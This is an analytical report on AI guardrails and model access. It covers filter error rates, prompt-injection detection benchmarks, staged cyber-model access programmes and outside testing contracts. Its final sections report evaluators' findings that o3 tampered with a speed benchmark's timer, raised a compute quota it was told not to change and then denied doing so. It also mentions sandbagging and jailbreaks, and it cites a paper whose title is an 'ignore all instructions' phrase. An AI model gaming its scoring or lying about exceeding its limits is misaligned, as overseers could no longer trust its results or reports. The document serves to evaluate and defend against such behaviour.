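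A second filter can help, as in OpenAI's arrangement. Suppose it examines only the 10,940 flagged requests, confirms 95 per cent of the harmful ones and clears 95 per cent of the harmless ones. About 900 correct alerts and 500 false ones remain, so 64 per cent of alerts are now correct. However, the two filters together miss 98 harmful requests, up from 50 with the first filter alone. This calculation assumes that the filters make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both run on the same underlying model.

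The 50 missed requests need separate attention because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 20 unrelated attempts has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one past the filter. The log can help the deployer spot this, since 19 blocked attempts from one account are much stronger evidence of an attack than a single alert.

### How well guards did in comparative tests

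Measured error rates are often higher than those in the example. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared four guards and a group of general-purpose models on the same labeled items and averaged the results over several sets of test questions. The last column below applies the measured rates to the million requests above.

| Filter | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Correct alerts if 0.1% of requests are harmful |
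|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 1.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 1.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.4% |
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.2% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for a real clinic, because test sets tend to include many harmless questions that look dangerous, while most medical notes look nothing like an attack. The comparison also covers Llama Guard 3 rather than its successor, and some guards were trained on material from the tests. The results still show a clear trade-off between false alarms and missed harmful items. ShieldGemma raised the fewest false alarms but missed half of the harmful items, while WildGuard missed only a ninth but flagged more than three times as many harmless ones.

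General-purpose models did much better than specialised guards in a test on legal contracts. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) measured how well filters find instructions planted in contracts for an AI reviewer to follow. It compared the guards with two Anthropic models, the powerful Opus 4.8 and the cheaper Haiku 4.5, and asked each model to judge whom an instruction addressed and what it would do. Both models raised fewer false alarms than the best guards and caught about four times as many of the attacks that the guards should have caught.

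The most practical arrangement was a cascade, in which Haiku checked every contract and Opus checked only those that Haiku had flagged. It caught 90 per cent of the attacks with no false alarms on the ordinary contracts. It also flagged none of a control set of harmless documents, while Haiku alone had flagged 80 per cent of them. The extra check cost about 0.02 cents per document, or 200 dollars for a million. Acting only when Haiku was at least 95 per cent confident was slightly cheaper, but it caught fewer attacks and still flagged 65 per cent of the control set.

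A tool that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in use. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester would need to run about 3,000 harmless documents without a false alarm. Even at a rate of 0.1 per cent, the notes company would get 999 false alarms in a million requests, about one for every harmful request.

The two comparisons got opposite results for general-purpose models, but they tested different things. *Safety-Flag* averaged results over several models that had to recognise many kinds of harmful content, while the contract study asked two recent models a precise question about one kind of attack. A notes company therefore can't assume that either ranking would hold for medical records.

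*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) shows how much results can depend on the test material. It tested the prompt-injection filter from LLM Guard, a widely used toolkit, on a mix of real attacks and harmless prompts in similar language. The filter caught none of the attacks when its threshold was set to flag no more than 1 per cent of the harmless prompts, and only 0.3 per cent of the attacks when that limit was raised to 5 per cent. Medical records could cause the same problem, because a doctor may legitimately write "disregard the previous medication list".

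Sellers' own tests can be informative, but the seller chooses the comparison and decides whether to publish it. In *Exstill* (2026), the maker of Polyglot-DC2-Guard tested it against four public guards on 72,229 items in six languages. Llama Guard 4 and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard were still among the reference products in November 2026. The maker's guard came within one point of the strongest competitor, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, on a score that combines missed harm and false alarms. On one measure of false alarms, it flagged 9.8 per cent of the items, against 17.8 to 29.2 per cent for gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard. These figures are useful, but a buyer would want somebody else to repeat the test.

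*Gate AI* compares Gate's filter with Lakera's published figures, and matches the false-alarm rates on most data sets so that neither product gains from a different threshold. This is fairer than comparing headline numbers. But Gate could try every threshold of its own filter, while each competitor appears only at the settings for which it had published results.

Feature lists need similar caution. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares five systems by whether they accept a new policy with each request, let users adjust their sensitivity, have public code, work in many languages and resist manipulation. OpenGuardrails is the only system with full marks, and is listed as the only one that combines adjustable policies with adjustable sensitivity. The list omits gpt-oss-safeguard, which appeared in the same month and also accepts a policy with each request.

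### Checking the filter again after a model change

A filter's error rates depend on the model it is used with and on the users. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests, the model refuses 90 per cent of them, and the output filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful answers. Five harmful answers get through. The developer then updates the model, which now refuses only 80 per cent of the requests and phrases its answers differently, so that the filter catches only 85 per cent. Thirty harmful answers now get through, six times as many, although the filter has not changed.

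An update can also increase false alarms. For example, if the new model adds a warning about overdoses to every summary, a filter tuned on the old summaries may flag the warning as a discussion of self-harm. The clinic would notice this quickly, but it would probably take longer to notice that more harmful answers were getting through, since missed cases don't trigger alerts.

The notes company can protect itself by running a fixed set of test cases through the whole system after each change. The set has to be large enough to distinguish a real decline from chance. With 20 harmful cases, a fall in the catch rate from 95 to 85 per cent means two extra misses, which could easily be chance. With 500 cases, it means 50 extra misses, and the company would have good reason to adjust the filter before using the new model.

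The company can run such a check only if it knows that something has changed, and developers do not always announce updates. They also discontinue models. *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI* (Cen, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The developer's own filters can change too. OpenAI says it often starts a new model with stricter rules and relaxes them as it learns about the risks in use. If the notes company tunes its filter during the strict first weeks, more material may reach that filter later.

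The time an integrator gets to prepare depends on its contract and the reason for the change. In August 2026, OpenAI gave the coding tool Cursor 76 days' notice that it would lose access, the longest its contract provided for. Anthropic's customers had almost no notice when they lost two models in June. A few weeks may be enough to rerun an automated test, but a clinic that needs doctors to review hundreds of new summaries would struggle to finish in that time.

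### What sellers cannot see

An independent seller usually builds its filter from public attacks, its customers' data and whatever it can learn by using the model. Unlike the developer, it does not know which attacks remain unfixed or how the model is about to change. The developer also sees requests from a huge number of customers, so it may recognise a new attack before any single seller has seen it.

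Developers also often withhold a model's intermediate reasoning, so guardrail products can't check it. In the example of the planted instruction, the final summary might read well and simply lack a diagnosis, and an output filter that reads only the summary would find nothing wrong. The model's reasoning might mention the letter's instruction to leave the diagnosis out, which a filter could detect.

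*TRACE* tested guards on both the reasoning text and the final response, which gives some idea of what a seller with fuller access could do. The guards differed widely in how they balanced missed harm against false alarms. YuFeng-XGuard outperformed Qwen3Guard at the same size on both kinds of text, possibly because it had more training data. Access to the reasoning would therefore help a seller only if its filter worked on that kind of text, and a filter trained on finished answers might need further training first.

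The filter gpt-oss-safeguard shows the reasoning behind its verdict, but this is no substitute for the summarising model's reasoning, which remains hidden unless the developer releases it.

Developers have understandable reasons to withhold this text. It would be good training material for a rival, and Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google prohibit customers from using their services or outputs to develop competing models. The text could also show an attacker how the model decides what to refuse. A developer could partly address both concerns by running the seller's filter inside its own systems and returning only the verdict. The seller would then have to trust the developer with its product, and the developer would have to accept a check it didn't design. EU law provides for written agreements on information between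 makers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers.

### Free tools and the purchase of Promptfoo

Developers give away tools that others try to sell. OpenAI, for example, has released the gpt-oss-safeguard classifier and ready-made policies to use with it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers these policies to companies whose products have teenage users. OpenAI also wrote a *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* with ROOST, a group that promotes open safety tools, to explain how to draft a policy and connect the classifier to a working product.

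Free tools can serve a developer's commercial interests, because integrators that can make safer products at less cost may buy more access to the developer's models. The integrator also bears much of the expense, since it has to run the classifier, write the policy and deal with false alarms. Sellers can build services on the free classifiers, but customers will probably pay less for a basic filter when they can download one.

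In March 2026 OpenAI also announced the purchase of Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses and runs repeatable tests of their behaviour. Promptfoo began in 2024 as an open-source project and later added a commercial platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). It had 23 employees and about 130,000 active users a month, and more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies used it. Neither company disclosed the price. OpenAI has reportedly also been interested in buying Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the internals of models.

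OpenAI (2026) planned to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that create and run AI agents. This would make testing the default for Frontier's customers, including many that might never have bought a separate tool. It would also put OpenAI, which supplies the model, in charge of the tests customers use to decide whether that model is safe enough.

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep supporting other developers' models. They said that customers build with a variety of models and that the open-source tools would continue to serve them. Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI and still publishes its code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and modify it. Sacra's investor research report *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral and several other suppliers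 whose models the software still supports.

Sacra expects the main problem to be trust rather than compatibility, because a company that uses several developers' models may prefer a tool that none of them owns. The concern is reasonable even if OpenAI keeps every promise, because attack tests need constant updates and OpenAI could prioritise attacks that matter for its own models while still supporting other developers' models. The open licence limits this danger because others could maintain an independent version, though they would have to pay for the work.

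### Losing access to the model

A filter is useless if the model it protects becomes unavailable. The best-documented cases of this involve coding tools, but a medical notes company or a seller that runs its filter on a developer's model faces much the same risk.

Windsurf was a start-up whose coding assistant used an Anthropic model by default. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off the start-up's access to its models. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) point out in *AI Neutrality* that Anthropic had another incentive, since it sold its own coding assistant, Claude Code. Outsiders would find it hard to separate the two motives, and either would have led to the same decision.

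Brookings reads Anthropic's terms as broad enough to cover any customer whose application competes with one of Anthropic's products. On that reading, a company that built a guardrail on Claude could lose access if Anthropic decided to sell a similar one. A notes company that had followed the contract study and used Haiku and Opus as its filter could lose that filter, and if its summariser also ran on Claude, it could lose both at once.

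Losing access to a model can also affect safety comparisons. In August 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude and said that OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on safety, coding and writing.

SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor in August 2026. OpenAI then announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and supply no new ones in the meantime. Its contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other Elon Musk companies had broken contracts with OpenAI. It also said that the capabilities of its upcoming model, Astra, made it more important to know how customers used the model.

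OpenAI extended the tool's access to its models on the day it was due to end. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that also gave the tool, by then called Grok Build, the newest GPT-6 models. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections covering how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI gave no details of these protections and did not explain its change of mind. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the new terms solved the safety problem or whether commercial interests outweighed it.

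A government order, by contrast, led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. The company had released them on 9 June, DW reported. Three days later, the American government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily disabled both models for everyone. It said the government had not given it specific details of the security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

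No contract with Anthropic could have guaranteed access under such an order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, suggests that developers and their customers consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. For the notes company, this could mean asking clinics about their doctors' citizenship.

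Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule that would forbid developers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers in price, speed or quality of service. The rule might have helped Windsurf but would not have helped Anthropic's customers in June. The Cursor case would be harder to judge, because the proposal accepts that a developer may have legitimate reasons to refuse a customer, which could include past breaches of contract. A regulator would need evidence of those breaches and of how the developer treated other customers with similar records.

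Competition gives integrators some protection without new rules. Brookings argues that a developer cannot destroy a customer by refusing service as long as the customer can switch to an equally capable model, and it mentions Chinese open-weight models as another option. But three developers held almost 90 per cent of the business market at the end of 2025, and the notes company would have to retest its summaries and retune its filters if it switched. It could do most of this work in advance by keeping a second model ready and running every test on both, at roughly twice the cost.

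## Early model access for security firms

Developers sometimes give a new model only to selected organizations at first, a practice called staged access. In April 2026, Anthropic had no safeguards strong enough to stop people from using its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to attack software. It therefore gave the model only to companies and non-profits whose software many others rely on, so that they could look for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Unlike evaluators, who get early access to study the model itself, these organizations use it to study their own software.

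Staged access works only if defenders fix the flaws they find before a comparable model reaches attackers. So far, defenders have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them, at least in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its programme on 7 April. The launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks.

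Anthropic offered up to 100 million dollars in credits, or about 2 million for each of the roughly 50 members if shared equally. Once the credits run out, members pay 25 dollars per million tokens the model reads and 125 dollars per million it writes. A scan that reads 10 million tokens and writes one million would cost 375 dollars. Anthropic also gave 4 million dollars to open-source organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

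By the first update, 45 days in, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Early on, Anthropic had also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would have let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

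In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

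Outsiders can check little of what the partners found in their own products, but the open-source work is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes running totals. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November, covering Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
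| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched (repaired in a new version) | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had sent them 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without a security firm's review.

The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but this figure makes the model look somewhat better than it was. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Claude also tended to rate findings as more severe than the maintainers did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the findings both had rated, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two severity classes and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent.

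Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. His later count for the company, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), finds only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Over about the same period, however, the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629. Until Anthropic explains the mismatch, outsiders cannot say with confidence whether repairs have stalled.

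Garrity also reports that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws he credits to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. He may be right, but the low number is equally consistent with a successful programme, because attackers have little use for flaws that defenders have already repaired.

### Daybreak and the limits on Astra

OpenAI stated a different principle in a blog post about Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for vetted users. The company doubted that it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", CyberScoop reports. *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* (Turner, 2026) describes how the company built on this scheme in May with Daybreak, which is meant to help developers write secure software from the start.

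Daybreak now has two levels of access, Blue and Red. Morris explains in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* that Blue provides the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for approved security work. Red provides specialised models for riskier research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which answers many requests that ordinary models refuse. Defenders often complained about such refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

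Much of this access goes to security companies and consultancies. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, KPMG, PwC, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the partners. The last three are also launch partners of Glasswing. A partner can use the models to test a client's systems, but the client never gets access to the models. If the notes company hired one of these firms, it would receive a list of flaws and perhaps help fixing them.

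GPT-6 Astra was released in September, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model at that level. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Daybreak Blue members will get access next, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*.

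Anthropic withheld a whole model, while OpenAI withheld only some of a model's functions. OpenAI's approach lets the notes company use Astra for its summaries straight away, but it relies on safeguards to keep everyone else from the dangerous functions. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one request in twelve still succeeded. Withholding the whole model avoids this problem but also delays every harmless use.

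### Is the head start long enough?

Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't revoke their access as it could with a closed model. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated this lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

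AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best even when it was released. The published lag of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. For most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

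A period of 4 to 7 months from the launch of Glasswing would have ended between early August and early November 2026. Whether a flaw can be repaired in that time depends on who has to repair it. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The other times in this example are invented.

| Step | Company repairing its own product | Volunteer project |
|---|---|---|
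| Confirm the flaw | 1 week | 10 weeks, mostly waiting for a reviewer |
| Write the patch | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Users install it | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Total | 7 weeks | 32 weeks |

The company would finish well within four months (about 17 weeks), while the volunteers would miss even the seven-month limit (about 30 weeks). The two-week average probably understates how long repairs take, since it can hardly include flaws that nobody had patched yet. At that point, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

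According to the dashboard totals, maintainers patched 208 flaws in roughly the eight weeks before 2 November. At that pace, the other 4,458 reported flaws would take about three years to patch. This estimate is crude because some of the reports are wrong or trivial and Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. But even if only a quarter of the reports needed a repair, some of the work would continue long after the seven months.

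Companies can fix their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker, publicly available model. The head start therefore seems long enough for a well-staffed software company but too short for many volunteer projects.

A patch also protects only those who install it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* that operators of critical infrastructure find patching especially hard. A hospital, for example, may have to test an update before installing it on machines in use.

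The 4 to 7 months should not be read as a deadline. AISI measured how quickly open-weight models caught up with models released up to February 2026, and warns that the result does not predict when they will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large jump. One early test suggests a longer lag. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) finds that Kimi K3, released 100 days after the launch of Glasswing, was still well below the newest closed models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did beat GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

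The simulated networks also had no staff to notice an intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. But AISI did little to get the best out of the open-weight models, and a determined attacker might try harder. Cost would not be much of an obstacle, since one long attempt on a network cost about $85 with the closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with V4-Pro.

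Most importantly, defenders can't tell from the lag which flaws an attacker would find, so they could repair thousands and still miss the one an attacker uses. Attackers also don't have to wait for an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview. Weaker public models can already find many flaws, and a jailbreak or a stolen account might give attackers access to a stronger closed model.

### How findings reached firms outside the programme

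Most outsiders benefit from Glasswing when they install patched software. Anthropic reports a flaw privately to the maintainers and normally publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released before the 90 days are up. The notes company would not see this process, but the next update to its web server might fix a flaw that Mythos Preview had found.

For flaws that are still secret, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Changing any word of the description would change the hash, so readers can later check that Anthropic has not rewritten its claim, but they can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious or even real. This only partly answers the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complains in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic withholds details and asks for trust.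 He also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests do show a large jump in Mythos Preview's cyber skills, but GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the same month.

From May, Anthropic also let security teams at qualifying customers request the tools that it and its partners had built, including software that maps a program's code, uses several copies of the model to search it and sorts the results. Cisco published the specification of its testing system for anyone to use. These tools work with public models, so they help companies that never got access to Mythos Preview.

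In October, Anthropic opened a scanning service for open-source projects, in which maintainers check the findings themselves. At the time, it said it had already sent almost 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It later found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them.

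This speeds up reporting by moving the checking to people who were already short of time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had judged 25 of Anthropic's reports by early November. They decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and rated the other six low severity. One project is a small sample, and curl's code may be cleaner than most, but if three out of four reports were wrong elsewhere too, the service could take up more of volunteers' time than it saved.

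OpenAI's counterpart, Patch the Planet, works with the security firm Trail of Bits to help projects fix the security problems that have been found. ITPro reports that more than 30 projects have joined, including curl and the programming language Python.

### Who gets protected first

Ji also asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI should set the terms of these partnerships and decide whom to invite. Governments and industry have traditionally organised such cooperation together. Anthropic defends its choice of partners by pointing to the harm at stake, estimating that a major attack on most of those it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. The criterion is sensible, but Anthropic applies it alone, and organisations it leaves out have no obvious place to appeal. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over.

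Since October, Anthropic has had three tiers of access for security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

| Tier | Meant for | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids | No target |

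Glasswing members move to the top tier, where Anthropic and the American government review each application together. This gives a public authority some say, but it may not reassure a European power company, which now needs the goodwill of a foreign government as well as a private firm. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. OpenAI also chooses its partners, although it objects to central decisions. It says it reviews their applications and contacts firms whose work it considers a good fit.

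Commercial ties make these choices harder to judge. Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic, though the launch statement does not mention this. Both companies, along with Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Free credits may also turn members into paying customers. OpenAI sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), so it has a financial interest in convincing companies that they need its models for protection.

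None of this proves favouritism. Any reasonable list of the world's most important software makers would include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a flaw in their products could harm far more people than a flaw in a small company's. Favouritism is harder to rule out further down the list, where a customer and a non-customer may be equally important. Outsiders could check for it if developers published the names of rejected applicants, or at least how many of them were customers. But rejected firms might not want attackers to know they are less well protected.

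Small deployers have waited longest for access. The notes company benefits from repairs to its operating system and web server, but nobody in Glasswing will review the code it wrote to connect the summariser to patient records. Until it gets access, a public model may refuse to help it test that code for weaknesses. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced cyber tools, about a thousand times as many as the 200 or so organisations it had admitted.

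The wait has since shortened. Defense Access covers recent Mythos models, so the notes company could apply and expect an answer in two days, six months after the first partners got theirs. It would have to verify its identity and confirm that it uses certain security controls, such as replacing its access keys every week. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source developers. Mboizi's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, with priority for defenders with few resources.

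Funding for access helps only if someone can act on the results. A clinic software company with four programmers and no security specialist could scan its code in an afternoon, then need months to work through the findings while keeping its product running. Such a company may benefit more from the training and technical support in OpenAI's offer than from the model.

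## Contracts for outside testing before release

Evaluators also get models early, under contracts that specify which version they test and what they may publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms and includes excerpts from its contracts. Comparing the releases of o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 suggests that OpenAI now gives evaluators deeper access. But it can still stop them from publishing conclusions that depend on non-public information.

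### Three kinds of outside assessment

In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation tests a model with its own methods and draws its own conclusions. Such evaluations of GPT-5, released in August 2025, covered working alone for long periods, deceiving overseers, planning laboratory experiments and attacking computer systems.

In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI chose this for its open-weight model gpt-oss. It retrained the model to be as capable as possible in areas such as biology and hacking, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve by doing the same. Few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated the experiment, so assessors spent several weeks studying the methods and results and recommending changes. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected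 the others. A review costs less than a new test, but it is based on the experiments that the developer chose to run.

OpenAI also asks subject experts to try a model on tasks from their own field. Before the launches of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, biologists and other specialists used a version that answers any request, including harmful ones. They scored how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

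If the developer of the medical summariser wanted to know how often its model leaves out allergies, an independent evaluator would build a new test, a reviewer would check how the developer counts these omissions, and a doctor would paste in some notes and rate the summaries.

By default, assessors get the model in the form that customers will use. For GPT-5, OpenAI also supplied early checkpoints, some of its own test results and versions with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could read the model's intermediate reasoning, or chain of thought. This can reveal whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging), which its answers alone may not show. OpenAI can agree not to store what assessors type, to keep their test questions secret, but this is not technically possible for every new model.

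### Payment and the right to publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. Some decline, and METR's *Evaluation reports* confirms that METR is one of them.

Assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their drafts to OpenAI, which says it checks them for confidential information and factual errors. But one of the printed contract excerpts allows an assessor to publish its own work only if OpenAI approves the text in writing, and does not limit the grounds for refusal. The excerpt also treats the assessor's results as OpenAI's confidential information, in particular anything learned from a model version that is not publicly available on the planned publication date.

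Suppose an evaluator finds on 1 March that a checkpoint hides its mistakes, and OpenAI launches a later version on 20 March. The checkpoint never becomes public, so on a literal reading the evaluator still needs approval to publish the finding after the launch. It could repeat the test on the released model and publish freely, as OpenAI confirmed in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers on safety. But the released model has its safeguards switched on and may not show its full reasoning, so OpenAI has the most control over the findings that depend most on special access.

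Another excerpt is milder, ending the duty of confidentiality after two years except for trade secrets. But two years is a long time for a model, and OpenAI has already withdrawn o3.

OpenAI also writes the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. It told the institute that it has the final say over what the card includes, although it shows evaluators any summary of their work before publication.

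### Fifteen days with o3

METR assessed both o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so its work gives the clearest comparison of the two releases.

| | o3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| General release | 16 April 2025 | 9 July 2026 |
| METR's report | 16 April 2025 | 26 June 2026 |
| Length of METR's work | 15 days | Not stated in its report |
| Version that METR tested | Earlier checkpoints | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards |
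| Chain of thought | METR judged o3 by its outputs | METR could read it |
| Later changes | OpenAI released a later version than the one METR tested | OpenAI released a new version in August |

The 15-day figure comes from OpenAI's system card for o3, while The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* gives three weeks. Both could be right if METR had access for three weeks but worked for only 15 days. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI put the longest continuous access for any outside evaluator of o3 at between two and three weeks. OpenAI also limited how many queries evaluators could send, but allowed them more than ordinary customers.

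Fifteen days of testing revealed some serious problems with o3. METR found that it cheated in about 1 per cent of its task attempts. In one test, where the task was to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by changing the timer so that the program only appeared fast. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o3 a computing quota of 100 credits and told it not to change the quota. The model raised it to 500 and later denied doing so. Pattern Labs, a security evaluator, set 36 hacking challenges, of which o3 solved 23 but none of the four hardest.

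Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's* quotes METR's warning that it had relatively little time to test o3 and used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that more work on the scaffolds would have produced higher scores, so its estimate that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks about an hour and a half long was probably too low.

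Shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut testing from months to days. *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) cited eight OpenAI employees and outside testers, who said they had six months to test GPT-4 but would have less than a week for o3. They also complained that OpenAI had retrained only older models to look for dangerous abilities, and that it tested checkpoints instead of the models it released, which a former employee also criticised.

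Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI pointed to faster, automated tests and described the checkpoints as nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI also said that no common standard required it to retrain models for such tests. It later retrained gpt-oss for this purpose.

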